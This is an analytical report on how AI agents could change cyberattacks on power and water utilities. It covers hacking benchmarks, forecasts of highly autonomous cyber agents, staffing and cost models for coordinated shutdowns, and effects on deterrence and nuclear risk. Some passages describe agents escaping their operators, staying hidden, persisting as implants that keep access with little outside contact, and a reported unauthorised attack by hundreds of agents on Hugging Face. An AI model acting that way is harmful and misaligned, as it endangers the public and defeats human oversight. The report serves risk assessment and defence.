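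### No known outage caused by an agent alone

As of autumn 2026, no AI agent was publicly known to have caused a power or water outage by itself. In Mexico, the agent did not get into the control network. The agencies that described the Siemens tools reported preparation for disruption. In Poland, AI probably wrote one script for use against a manufacturer. The Iranian hackers suspected of shutting down the British generator may have used AI, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

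Investigators would have trouble recognising an intrusion by an AI agent, because an agent leaves much the same traces as a person. The campaign of September 2025 came to light because the hackers used Anthropic's service, and the Mexican one because Gambit recovered the intruder's files. If a state runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, no AI company can monitor how the model is used. The known cases therefore probably under-represent the most careful users.

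### Attack plans on paper

Tests can measure abilities that hackers have not yet shown in public. In October 2026 Frenos published a study of ten AI models, which it did not name. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes the results. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, and in 2,520 of them the models tried to construct a complete plan of attack on an industrial system. Each model received an objective and information about a target, and had to work out the steps to reach the objective.

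Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether the low scorers lacked the knowledge or refused to help, a distinction that is important when using the study to judge a particular model.

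The models only planned attacks on paper, so they did not have to get into a network, cope with equipment that behaved differently from its documentation, or avoid an operator who was watching. They also started with information that a real intruder has to collect, and collecting it took the attackers in Ukraine months. Frenos sells tests of industrial networks, so it benefits when utilities worry about their security. On the other hand, its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools would have given the models "more of an edge".

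### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has models carry out attacks instead of planning them. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

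*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the corporate range with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which an attacker could do with money and no extra skill, improved results by up to 59 percent. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

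In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed to finish the industrial range because it got stuck in the part that imitates an office network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle control equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested by 13 May, finished both ranges.

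| Model | When reported | Corporate range finished | Industrial range finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released up to February 2026 | Early 2026 | Never; best run 22 of 32 steps | Never; best run 3 of 7 steps |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |
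| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 attempts | No result reported |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds in 3 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent. The industrial result still shows that a model can carry out an attack on a simulated control system from first access to the end without help.

The models faced much easier conditions than an intruder in a real utility. They began with access to the network, knew that a route to the goal existed, and had up to 100 million tokens to find it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that the corporate range has no active defenders or defensive software and that a model is not penalised for triggering alerts. An agent that would set off alarms within an hour in a monitored network can therefore score as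 well as a stealthy one. UK AISI is building ranges with defences.

Alerts also affect the cost of an attack. The cost per success is the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. At $85 for a run of 100 million tokens, the price for two earlier Anthropic models, a 30 percent success rate would mean about $283 per success. This calculation only holds when failures have no consequences. An intruder can retry an exploit indefinitely on a private copy of the equipment, but a failed attempt inside a utility may lead staff to shut the intruder out.

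Some of these abilities are now spreading to models that anyone can download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A run cost an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though neither finished the corporate range. Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer Moonshot scheduled for open release in late July, finished the range about three months after the first closed model did. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

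Researchers have also tested AI on real controllers. In September 2026 the security company Forescout reported that it had used Claude to adapt a known attack on a WAGO controller to work on another device. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers think significant hurdles remain before a model could do this without human guidance. The test was closer to real equipment than the simulated ranges are, but the model had more help.

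### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In 2026 researchers proposed the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for a system that does not yet exist. A HACCA could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. It would have to be at least as capable as a criminal group of ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, places such a group in the middle of the five levels it uses to rank attackers.

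The definition requires the ability to hack and to run an organisation, which means renting or stealing computing power, finding money, coordinating many copies, and avoiding detection and shutdown. The researchers included the organisational abilities because they worry about a system that escapes its operators as well as one that obeys them. The agents in the known campaigns fell well short of this definition, since people supplied the infrastructure and directed the work.

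The researchers estimated that HACCAs could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assumed that a HACCA needs a time horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, meaning that it can complete tasks that would take a human expert that long half the time. They then counted how many times the current horizon would have to double to reach 192 hours.

The projection for software engineering starts from 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours requires an increase of about 29 times, or 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives a date of late 2028. The projection for hacking starts from 1 hour and 20 minutes in mid-2025 and requires 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives a date of spring 2030.

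The doubling times already look too long. In February 2026 UK AISI cut its estimate for hacking from 8 months to 4.7. It also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024, using data from METR, the research group whose measurements the forecast used. The table repeats the calculation with the newer rates. Both rates are for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, so the table assumes that the 50 percent horizon has grown equally fast.

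| Skill | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at the original rate | Date at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 4.9 | Late 2028 | About September 2027 |
| Hacking | 1 hour 20 minutes, mid-2025 | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028 |

This calculation moves the range from 2028–2030 to 2027–2028. Even the newer rates may be too slow, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed substantially above the 4.7-month trend. UK AISI said it was unclear whether this marked a lasting change. Its test also no longer measures the best models well, because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

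Tests from September 2026 point to further rapid progress. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, compares that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. In a separate test of attack scenarios, it rose from 27 to 59 percent. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models at cyber tasks.

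Neither OpenAI model solved any of Irregular's "elite" challenges, the hardest level. This is the most important evidence against an early date, because a HACCA must, by definition, succeed against well-defended networks.

The forecast has other weaknesses that newer doubling rates don't fix. The tests hardly measure long-term stealth, so an agent that can do a task that takes an expert a month may still be unable to stay hidden for a month in a network where someone is looking for it. The forecast also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 cuts the starting horizon for software engineering from 6 hours and 34 minutes to 55 minutes. If an operation has ten steps that can't be retried, an agent with an 80 percent chance of success at each step has about an 11 percent chance of completing the operation. It needs 99 percent at each step to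 reach 90 percent overall.

Coordination may be less of an obstacle than it seemed when the researchers made their forecast, since about 700 OpenAI agents joined in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. However, a HACCA needs every ability on the list, so its date depends on the ability that takes longest to develop. The researchers called their estimate a suggestive sketch, and using the faster rates doesn't change that.

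An agent could disrupt a poorly defended utility long before it met this definition. The people who stopped water plants in July 2026 did so through exposed controllers, without months of stealth. That same month, UK AISI judged Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security" once it was inside them, as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. Many town utilities run such networks, but an agent that takes over the office computers still has to reach the pumps.

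## How AI agents would change the speed and scale of a coordinated shutdown

A coordinated shutdown takes many skilled people because someone has to break into each site, study it and keep the access working. According to GovAI, the largest attacks appear to be limited by the capacity to do this at dozens to hundreds of sites, which the most capable states may already have. Agents might give others that capacity. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that AI programs could search continuously for weaknesses, adapt to defences and attack many targets simultaneously, and could give this ability to rogue actors who lack it today.

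The claim fits some steps of an attack much better than others, because a shortage of labour is only one thing that slows attackers down. They also need to know the particular site, test their methods on real equipment and work within the limits of physics.

### What slows each step

Breaking into an office network mostly takes labour. Attackers look for devices with known flaws, write deceptive emails and try stolen passwords, and each additional target takes more hours. Simple programs, such as the Chinese group QTFY's scanning platform, have long done the searching. Agents would help more when an exploit fails on a particular firewall, because they could find out why without a person having to do it. They could remove much of the labour that limits how many networks attackers can enter, at least where utilities have weak security.

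Staying hidden also takes work over months or years. Someone has to renew stolen passwords, notice when the utility replaces a server and decide when to stay inactive. An agent could monitor hundreds of networks and renew passwords in them at the same time. It is less clear whether it would stay inactive at the right times, because the simulated networks on which researchers have tested agents did not penalise them for setting off alerts.

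Getting from the office network to the control network depends on how the utility has connected the two. If staff share accounts between them, or a supplier has a maintenance link, finding the route is again a matter of searching. At Monterrey's water utility, Claude found a possible route within hours. Some utilities have an air gap, meaning their control systems have no network connection to anything else. An attacker can't cross it with more work at a keyboard and needs an insider, or a device that a worker carries in without knowing what is on it. People would have to arrange that at each of a hundred sites. But only 16 percent of organisations in a 2024 SANS Institute survey had isolated their control or safety systems in this way.

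Learning how a plant works has slowed human teams the most. Part of this is reading stolen diagrams, manuals and alarm lists, possibly thousands of them, to work out which breaker feeds which district. Agents could do this reading much faster, but they would miss anything that was never written down, such as a pump that staff always start by hand because its controller is unreliable.

Testing also limits how quickly an attack can be prepared. An attacker who wants to break a machine has to buy similar equipment, wait for delivery and see how it behaves, and faster programming doesn't shorten the delivery time. Most of this is unnecessary if the attacker only wants to stop controllers. At the second Polish heat plant, 11 days of preparation were enough.

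Launching an attack on many sites at once takes little labour, because malware can be set to run at a chosen time. In Ukraine, the attackers opened breakers by hand in 2015 and used a program to do it in 2016. Agents would help more when something goes wrong. The destructive program in the Polish substations stopped after its first failure, whereas an agent could have tried another method or moved on to the next device.

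Once a cascade starts, the attacker's speed hardly matters, because the grid's own relays spread it. The Iberian cascade took about 90 seconds. Batteries International, a trade publication, describes a modelled attack on battery storage in which the blackout unfolds in under two minutes. An attack carried out in seconds instead of minutes might still help to start a cascade, since operators would have less time to correct the first failures.

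*Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021), a survey of attacks on electricity networks, considers it technically difficult to start a shutdown through many small devices because the attacker has to control a large number of them at once. It also notes that botnets already control hundreds of thousands to millions of devices. A botnet can grow that large without AI agents because its devices are alike and one method works on all of them. Agents would make the most difference where sites differ and each needs its own method.

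Mechanical safety devices also limit the damage an agent could do. However long it studied a plant, it might find no command that would burst a vessel with a working relief valve, because the valve contains no software. The researchers who proposed the term HACCA think agents of this kind would be well suited to disrupting many plants at once, but that physical destruction would be far harder because it requires engineering expertise and experiments on real equipment.

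Among the late steps of an attack, speed could matter a great deal only in keeping the service down. A restart takes hours, and an attacker who still has access could interfere at each stage. A hundred copies of an agent might be able to follow engineers' work at a hundred sites, which a human team could hardly do. Leon Panetta, a former American defence secretary, worries that AI will help attackers cut power and disable the backup systems needed for recovery, according to Axios' *The Big One*, a 2026 survey of seven former officials and security experts. Staff can shut the agent out by disconnecting the control network and working the equipment by hand, if there are enough of them.

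That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of sites grows. Office computers can often recover together from automatic backups, but specialists may have to reprogram control equipment one device at a time. If 100 sites each needed a specialist team for two days and the region had ten teams, the last repair would finish after 20 days. An attacker with access to many sites could therefore cause a long outage without lasting damage to any of them, unless local staff could run the sites by hand while they waited.

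### A staffing model

In a simple model, agents do a share *a* of the work in almost no time and at almost no cost. Staff do the remaining 1 − *a*, so the same number of people finish 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. They are five times as fast if agents do 80 percent of the work, and ten times as fast at 90 percent. Anthropic's estimate of the share done by AI in the espionage campaign of September 2025 was in this range, although that campaign involved spying on office networks.

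As an illustration, preparing 100 sites at six person-months each would take 600 person-months of work. Fifty staff would need 12 months without agents, 2.4 months if agents did 80 percent of the work, and 1.2 months if agents did 90 percent. These times count only the work left for people, which halves when the agents' share rises from 80 to 90 percent.

The attackers could instead use the gain to prepare more sites. In the same 12 months, the 50 staff could prepare 500 sites at 80 percent or 1,000 at 90 percent.

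The most capable AI needs a lot of computing, whereas automated hacking tools have mostly needed little, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and hacking. A long run cost $85 in some of UK AISI's tests. At that price, 1,000 runs for each of 100 sites would cost $8.5 million. RAND's ranking of attackers allots up to 100 people and $10 million to a standard operation by a leading cyber power, so such a state could afford the runs, but a criminal group with $1 million could not. *Tipping the Scales* predicts that the expense will burden defenders more than attackers, because defenders would have to protect every device, while attackers can choose where to strike.

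### Where the model breaks

The model treats all work as alike. Suppose that four of the six months at each site are spent on hacking and two on engineering, which means working out what the equipment does and what would stop it. If agents do 90 percent of the hacking and none of the engineering, people still have to do 2.4 months of work at each site, and the plan takes 4.8 months instead of 1.2. The attack plans in the Frenos study suggest that agents can already do some of the engineering, although nobody has shown publicly that those plans would work at a real plant.

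People also have to check the agents' work, as the hackers had to check Claude's in the 2025 espionage campaign. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do that work, the plan takes 5.5 months.

A shortage of engineers could cancel the gain. In this example the engineering takes 200 person-months, and hackers can't simply take it over. If only 17 of the 50 staff are control engineers, the work would take them about 12 months, however fast the agents do everything else.

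| Assumption for 100 sites and 50 staff | Time needed |
|---|---|
| No agents | 12 months |
| Agents do 80 percent of all work | 2.4 months |
| Agents do 90 percent of all work | 1.2 months |
| Agents do 90 percent of the hacking and none of the engineering | 4.8 months |
| The same, and people check the agents' work | 5.5 months |
| The same, and only 17 of the staff are control engineers | About 12 months |

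This works against the attacker mainly when the sites differ. If 100 sites share a controller and a contractor's layout, as many of the American water systems attacked in July 2026 may have, engineers need to work out the method only once. The savings from agents are then much closer to those in the simple model, but so are the savings from an ordinary program that repeats the method.

Intruders may spend weeks waiting for an administrator to log in to a certain machine, or work only during office hours to avoid notice. If getting established in a network unnoticed takes three months, 100 agents can do it in 100 networks at once, but each network will still take three months.

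Mistakes matter more as the number of sites rises. In the earlier example of 100 sites, each with a 1 percent risk of discovery, the operation had about a 37 percent chance of staying hidden. If mistakes by the agents raised the risk at each site to 3 percent, that chance would fall to about 5 percent.

However, a faster operation gives defenders less time to find the footholds. If attackers add sites at a steady rate and strike as soon as the last is ready, the average foothold is six months old at the end of a 12-month operation and 1.2 months old at the end of a 2.4-month one. Agents could then be five times as likely to be detected in any given month without raising the overall risk of detection. This assumes the risk builds up evenly over time, but much of it comes from actions such as guessing passwords, which are no harder to detect when an agent does them quickly.

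Attackers can't rehearse a cascade on a real grid, so they can't test the whole plan in advance. AI agents could simulate cascades many more times than people could, but the simulations may be wrong. The Carnegie Mellon University team that surveyed grid specialists found that much published work relies on synthetic or outdated maps of the grid, and that researchers who model reserves and load shedding differently often reach conflicting results. Most studies also assume normal operation, although weaknesses often emerge when a grid is under stress. A state that has stolen a utility's real diagrams has better information than these researchers, but it still has to guess the condition of the grid on the day of the attack.

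Attackers could partly make up for untested commands that fail by preparing more sites. If the commands work at only half of the sites, attackers can prepare twice as many, which agents would make practical. This works if the failures are independent, but copies of one agent that read the same manual are likely to misunderstand the same device in the same way, so one mistake could make the commands fail at every site with that device.

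### Cheaper footholds

Keeping access may take even more labour than gaining it. At the 5 percent monthly loss assumed earlier, a team holding 100 prepared sites must replace five a month. At six person-months each, that would occupy 30 of the 50 staff full-time. If agents did 80 percent of the work, six people could do the rest, and at 90 percent, three could. All 50 staff could maintain about 167 sites without agents, 833 at 80 percent and 1,667 at 90 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because the same reservations about engineering and checking apply.

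The paper that proposed the term HACCA predicts that such agents would change how states behave. An intelligence service now has to be careful about using a foothold in a way that reveals it, because replacing it takes months of skilled work. If agents made footholds easy to replace, states could seek them more aggressively and treat them as more expendable. This would weaken one of the present reasons for restraint, since an attacker would lose less future access and intelligence by using a foothold.

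Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry because "it makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything", as Mandia told Axios. This argument assumes those resources are scarce, and AI agents might weaken it by making ordinary access plentiful. But knowledge of how to damage particular equipment could stay scarce, so Mandia could still be right about the most destructive attacks.

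Footholds that take little effort to gain are also easier to lose together. If agents enter 800 utilities through the same flaw in one make of firewall, using a single foothold may reveal the flaw, and one update could close all 800 routes. A state could use one foothold without losing much else only if its other footholds did not depend on the same method.

The researchers also describe agents that stay inside a network as a kind of implant. An ordinary implant has to contact its operators for instructions, and defenders can find it by looking for that traffic. An agent could react to changes in the network, look for new passwords and keep its access with little outside contact. If defenders cut the utility's internet connection during a blackout, an agent already inside could in principle keep interfering with the restart.

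The use of AI agents in a coordinated shutdown is still mostly a forecast. The most capable models run on specialised servers that a town utility doesn't own, so an agent based on one would have to communicate with a computer elsewhere, and defenders could detect that traffic. A smaller model could run on an office computer without outside contact, but it would be less capable and might slow the machine enough for someone to notice. For many purposes, a short program set to run on a certain date would be enough. It also needs no outside contact, but it can't adapt if the utility replaces the equipment before then.

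### A quantitative estimate for utilities

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, tries to quantify the effect of AI. It covers nine kinds of attack, including sabotage of a regional electricity utility and of a much larger one. In the smaller scenario, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days, and in the larger one about a million do. Both figures are well below GovAI's 100 million people.

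The research team, led by the organisation SaferAI, calculates expected damage per year by multiplying four quantities:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage would grow about fivefold, because the formula multiplies them together.

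The team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods that groups them under 14 objectives, such as gaining entry or moving between machines. The model assumes that an attacker has to succeed at every step it includes, so it multiplies the probabilities for the steps to get the overall probability of success. Each step's estimate is for an attacker who has already succeeded at the step before.

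The team first used public data about past attacks to estimate a baseline for attackers who get no real help from AI, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. It then tied the estimates to two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For example, an estimator might give a best guess and a range for how likely a certain attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI that can solve Cybench tasks up to a given difficulty. The team sampled repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution of possible annual damage for each of three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve the full range of test tasks.

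The AI estimates for the utility scenarios came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rather than human specialists. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked through only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, which alone required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the model answer as five imaginary specialists, such as a threat analyst and a malware engineer. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

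On these estimates, expected damage in both utility scenarios was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and highest with the hypothetical AI. The simulated specialists thought that the 2025 AI could not yet help meaningfully with the sophisticated exploits needed against the large utility, but that the hypothetical AI probably could. As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones. But successful attacks rose less against large utilities than against small ones, so AI might increase attempts more than successes.

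The direction of these results is more useful than their size, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. In some cases, people expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated specialists did. If the same bias affects the utility scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low. The results are also out of date, since models tested in 2026 have gone well beyond the AI of October 2025.

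Other assumptions push the estimates up. The model assumes that attackers can use the AI without restriction and that defences don't improve. A critic raised the second point in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online discussion of the work, arguing that attacks would multiply if they paid well and that defenders would respond to heavy losses. The critic thought experts should therefore estimate the total risk directly, allowing for these reactions. The team replied that specialists find narrow questions easier to answer and that a detailed model shows where they disagree. It accepted that treating the quantities as independent was a limiting assumption, and that using a static model was probably the approach's biggest drawback. It hopes to use both methods and check one against the other.

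The number of attempts per year is hardest to estimate for a state that is pre-positioning. A government that keeps its access for a war makes no attempts in a quiet year and perhaps hundreds in the first hour of a conflict. The number depends on a political decision, which tests of AI hacking ability can't predict. The model is therefore more useful for estimating whether an attack would succeed than how often a state would launch one.

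### States with large staffs and attackers without them

The strongest states could easily assign fifty people for a year, since they reportedly assigned thousands to Nitro Zeus. Agents would not give such a state a new ability, and GovAI considers the effect on its behaviour unclear, but they could shorten the preparation. If preparing 100 sites took five months instead of a year, a state might be able to wait until relations worsened, rather than begin before it knew whether a crisis was coming. The paper that proposed the term HACCA suggests that states could launch operations on demand, without months of preparation. That is plausible for exposed or familiar equipment, but much less so for sites where engineers still have to work out and test a method.

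Agents could also help a strong state keep up cyberattacks during a long war. Russia had too few hackers to maintain a high rate of cyberattacks in Ukraine, which is one explanation for why they achieved so little compared with its missiles. A software update can make a hacking tool useless, so each new attack takes more skilled work. Agents could do much of that work, although a government that is already bombing power stations has less need for cyberattacks.

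Weaker attackers gain more from agents, relative to what they can do now. In the simple model, ten people would need five years to prepare 100 sites without agents, one year with agents doing 80 percent of the work, and six months with agents doing 90 percent. If people still had to do the engineering, the same group would need two years. A group without control engineers could not prepare the sites unless AI also supplied the engineering knowledge.

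Weaker attackers would do better to choose sites they can disrupt without engineering work. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, told Axios that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" rather than creating entirely new risks, and exposed controllers with default passwords are one such weakness. The most likely early result from such attackers is therefore more outages like those of July 2026, spread over more towns, not a regional blackout. These outages could still do more harm if they happened at the same time, because small towns would compete for the same few repair specialists.

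Groups with some state support fall in between. If agents could do 80 percent of the work that took CyberAv3ngers 18 months, the group might build its next set of tools in less than four months, provided it could get the controllers to test them on.

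## How AI agents affect deterrence and the risk of an unintended shutdown

If AI agents let more attackers keep access to more networks, governments may find it easier to threaten one another with blackouts. They may also be more likely to cause one by accident.

### Whether agents strengthen the threat

The researchers who proposed the term HACCA expect such agents to change deterrence very little. They accept that agents could let a state threaten much worse damage than it can now. But a state that proves it has agents inside a rival's utilities also tells the rival where to look for them. They conclude that conventional and nuclear weapons will remain better deterrents.

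A state that reveals a foothold to prove its threat is real would lose that foothold, but agents would make it easier to replace. Suppose a state holds 100 footholds and reveals five. Under the earlier staffing model, agents could cut the work of replacing those five from 30 person-months to three. The loss would stay that small only if the other 95 did not depend on the same means of access.

Published tests also provide some evidence of what a state could do. When UK AISI reports that a model has completed an attack on a simulated industrial network, every government learns roughly what a state with that model could do, without any state exposing a foothold. A rival would still not know whether the state had entered the utilities that matter, or whether it would carry out an attack that invited retaliation. The researchers' claim therefore holds for access to specific sites but is too strong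 for the general ability to break into utilities.

AI agents would make a threat harder to withdraw. A government that called off its human hackers could be fairly sure that they had left. If its agents had spent months renewing their own access, it might not know every network they were in, so even an honest promise to leave would be less reliable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tried to gain a monopoly on the most advanced systems. The researchers who proposed the term HACCA list the power supply of AI companies among the possible targets. They doubt that the threat would work, since a government can't easily check whether a rival could disable its AI projects on demand. But states that adopted the idea would have a new reason to keep footholds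 in each other's power networks.

### More attackers, some with little to lose

The threat of punishment works best on governments that have a lot to lose. The researchers give an illustrative timeline for how the most capable agents might spread beyond those governments. At first only the United States and China could afford such agents, which would cost tens of millions of dollars to develop. One to three years later, Russia, Iran, North Korea and possibly organised criminals could run them. Three to seven years after the first agents, most technically skilled people with a few thousand dollars could run them too. The early stages could be shorter, because open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

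Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the US Air Force's cyber forces, said in August 2026 that AI was giving non-state groups access to advanced hacking, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a paper on civilians who take part in cyber conflict, calls the technical basis for autonomous attacks by civilians "no longer speculative". Most of its evidence is about what AI models can do, however, and one of its main examples of actual use involves a Russian state group.

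AI agents could change which targets attackers choose. Small water systems used to be hardly worth attacking, because the work was slow and a successful attack affected only one town. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI makes them worthwhile targets by letting attackers work on many at once, according to the Center for AI Safety.

The Center for AI Safety compares an AI that could attack infrastructure entirely on its own to a nuclear weapon, and says the AI might be easier to acquire. The point about acquisition is sound, but the comparison of harm goes far beyond what hackers are confirmed to have done. The worst confirmed blackout they have caused lasted six hours.

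More attackers would also make it harder to know whom to punish. An agent could copy another group's language and working hours more easily than a team of people could, though it may not be able to copy the group's methods. After the Minnesota attacks, investigators already had to consider whether someone was posing as Iran. A small group that wanted two larger powers to fight could pose as one of them.

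### Less time to decide

Hensley said that agents compress months or years of reconnaissance and preparation into "minutes and seconds". This exaggerates how quickly they could prepare an attack on an unfamiliar power station, but it is closer to the truth for an office network with weak security. Governments often see a war coming because armies take weeks to move. If an attacker could prepare much of a cyberattack within days, its rivals would have less warning and less time to judge its intentions.

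If defenders searched faster, they would also put pressure on the attacker, which might strike before it lost its access. In the earlier example, defenders needed four weeks to remove 94 percent of the footholds. If their agents did the same work in a day, the attacker would lose the same access, but its leaders would have one day instead of four weeks to decide how to respond.

Agents on the attacker's side would have the opposite effect. If they could regain half the lost footholds, the attacker would lose half as much by waiting. An early strike would then be worthwhile only if the resulting war harmed the attacker no more than half as much as in the original example. Nobody has shown which effect would be stronger, and the answer could differ between well-defended power companies and small water utilities.

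Agents could also reduce misjudgement by improving espionage. A government that can read its rival's plans is less likely to mistake an exercise for a mobilisation. But if only one side gained this advantage, the other might assume it had lost all its secrets, including the positions of its nuclear submarines, and consider striking first.

### Authorising agents in advance

A government that expects to have only minutes to respond may authorise agents in advance to act when certain conditions are met. In a mild form, an agent may disconnect an infected computer without asking. In the most dangerous form, agents could open breakers abroad if the power failed at home.

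In April 2026 the US Army's cyber command set up Task Force Lexington to train AI agents for jobs its human specialists do. The command assigns agents to operate, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that every agent still worked under human supervision. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do alone, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) reports, citing internal documents, that the military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.

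Eubank also said that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 130 working days. If a person needed one day to check the work, the check would add less than 1 percent to the officer's time but half to the agent's. As agents get faster, human checks look more like the main delay, which explains the pressure to drop them.

The Army intends to loosen its limits on AI agents gradually. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank asking how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and reports that none of the agents had yet strayed. Under Project Griffin, the Army is also paying two companies to build agents that respond to intrusions without waiting for a person. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, explained the project by asking how the Army could respond to thousands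 of autonomous attacks at once.

Pugh said that the Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90 percent of the time, so it would miss about 100 attacks in every 1,000. False alarms matter at least as much as missed attacks once an AI agent acts on what it detects, because a false alarm could lead the agent to shut down a healthy system.

Defending one's own network carries much less risk of war than attacking someone else's, and the Army's approach is cautious. But other governments can see that the United States is training agents to attack networks and can't inspect the limits the Army sets, so they may loosen their own rules to keep up. The paper that proposed the term HACCA recommends that senior officials approve every high-risk offensive operation after a written assessment of the risks. This would prevent the most dangerous kind of advance authorisation, provided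 officials had time to read the assessment.

### Attacks that reach nuclear command networks

A nuclear-armed state relies on satellites, sensors and communication lines to detect an attack and give orders to its forces. Some of these also carry ordinary military traffic. Hackers who meant to disrupt only conventional forces could therefore blind part of a rival's nuclear warning system without knowing it. The rival might take the loss of warning as preparation for a first strike. Its leaders would have little time to find out whether it was, since a Russian missile reaches the United States in about 25 minutes.

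The researchers think this is a more likely route to nuclear war than an attack on a power grid. A state that deliberately blacks out its rival has probably already prepared for a conventional war, and an attack on civilian systems usually leaves time to talk. They expect agents to add to the danger because agents make operations cheaper, and so more frequent, and because operators understand an agent's errors less well than those of ordinary malware.

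Shutting down part of a public power grid could also affect military bases, because many of them draw on it. An agent told to cut the supply to a port might choose a substation that also feeds a base with a nuclear role. Backup generators would probably keep the base working, but its commanders would know only that someone had cut their power during a crisis.

American commanders have judged the current cyber threat to their nuclear command system fairly minimal, mainly because much of the equipment is old and has few outside connections. Modernisation will add connections. The United States and China probably know which of each other's networks to avoid, but criminals and states with weaker intelligence services may not. Emergency talks may also be slower, since the Kremlin said in 2024 that its special crisis line to Washington was not in use.

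### Spillover

An attack can also do more than the attackers intended. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data and spread by itself between computers. They could not control it after its release. Ukraine was the main target, but the program crossed borders through company networks and did billions of dollars of damage around the world. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

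NotPetya followed fixed rules, whereas an agent can consider whose machine it has reached and leave if the machine is outside its orders, which could make spillover less likely. But the agent would have to recognise the boundary, which is difficult in shared networks. In Poland, the attacker got from a wind farm to an unrelated heat plant over a private mobile network that both used. An agent searching for a way forward might find such a route and mistake the second plant for part of the first.

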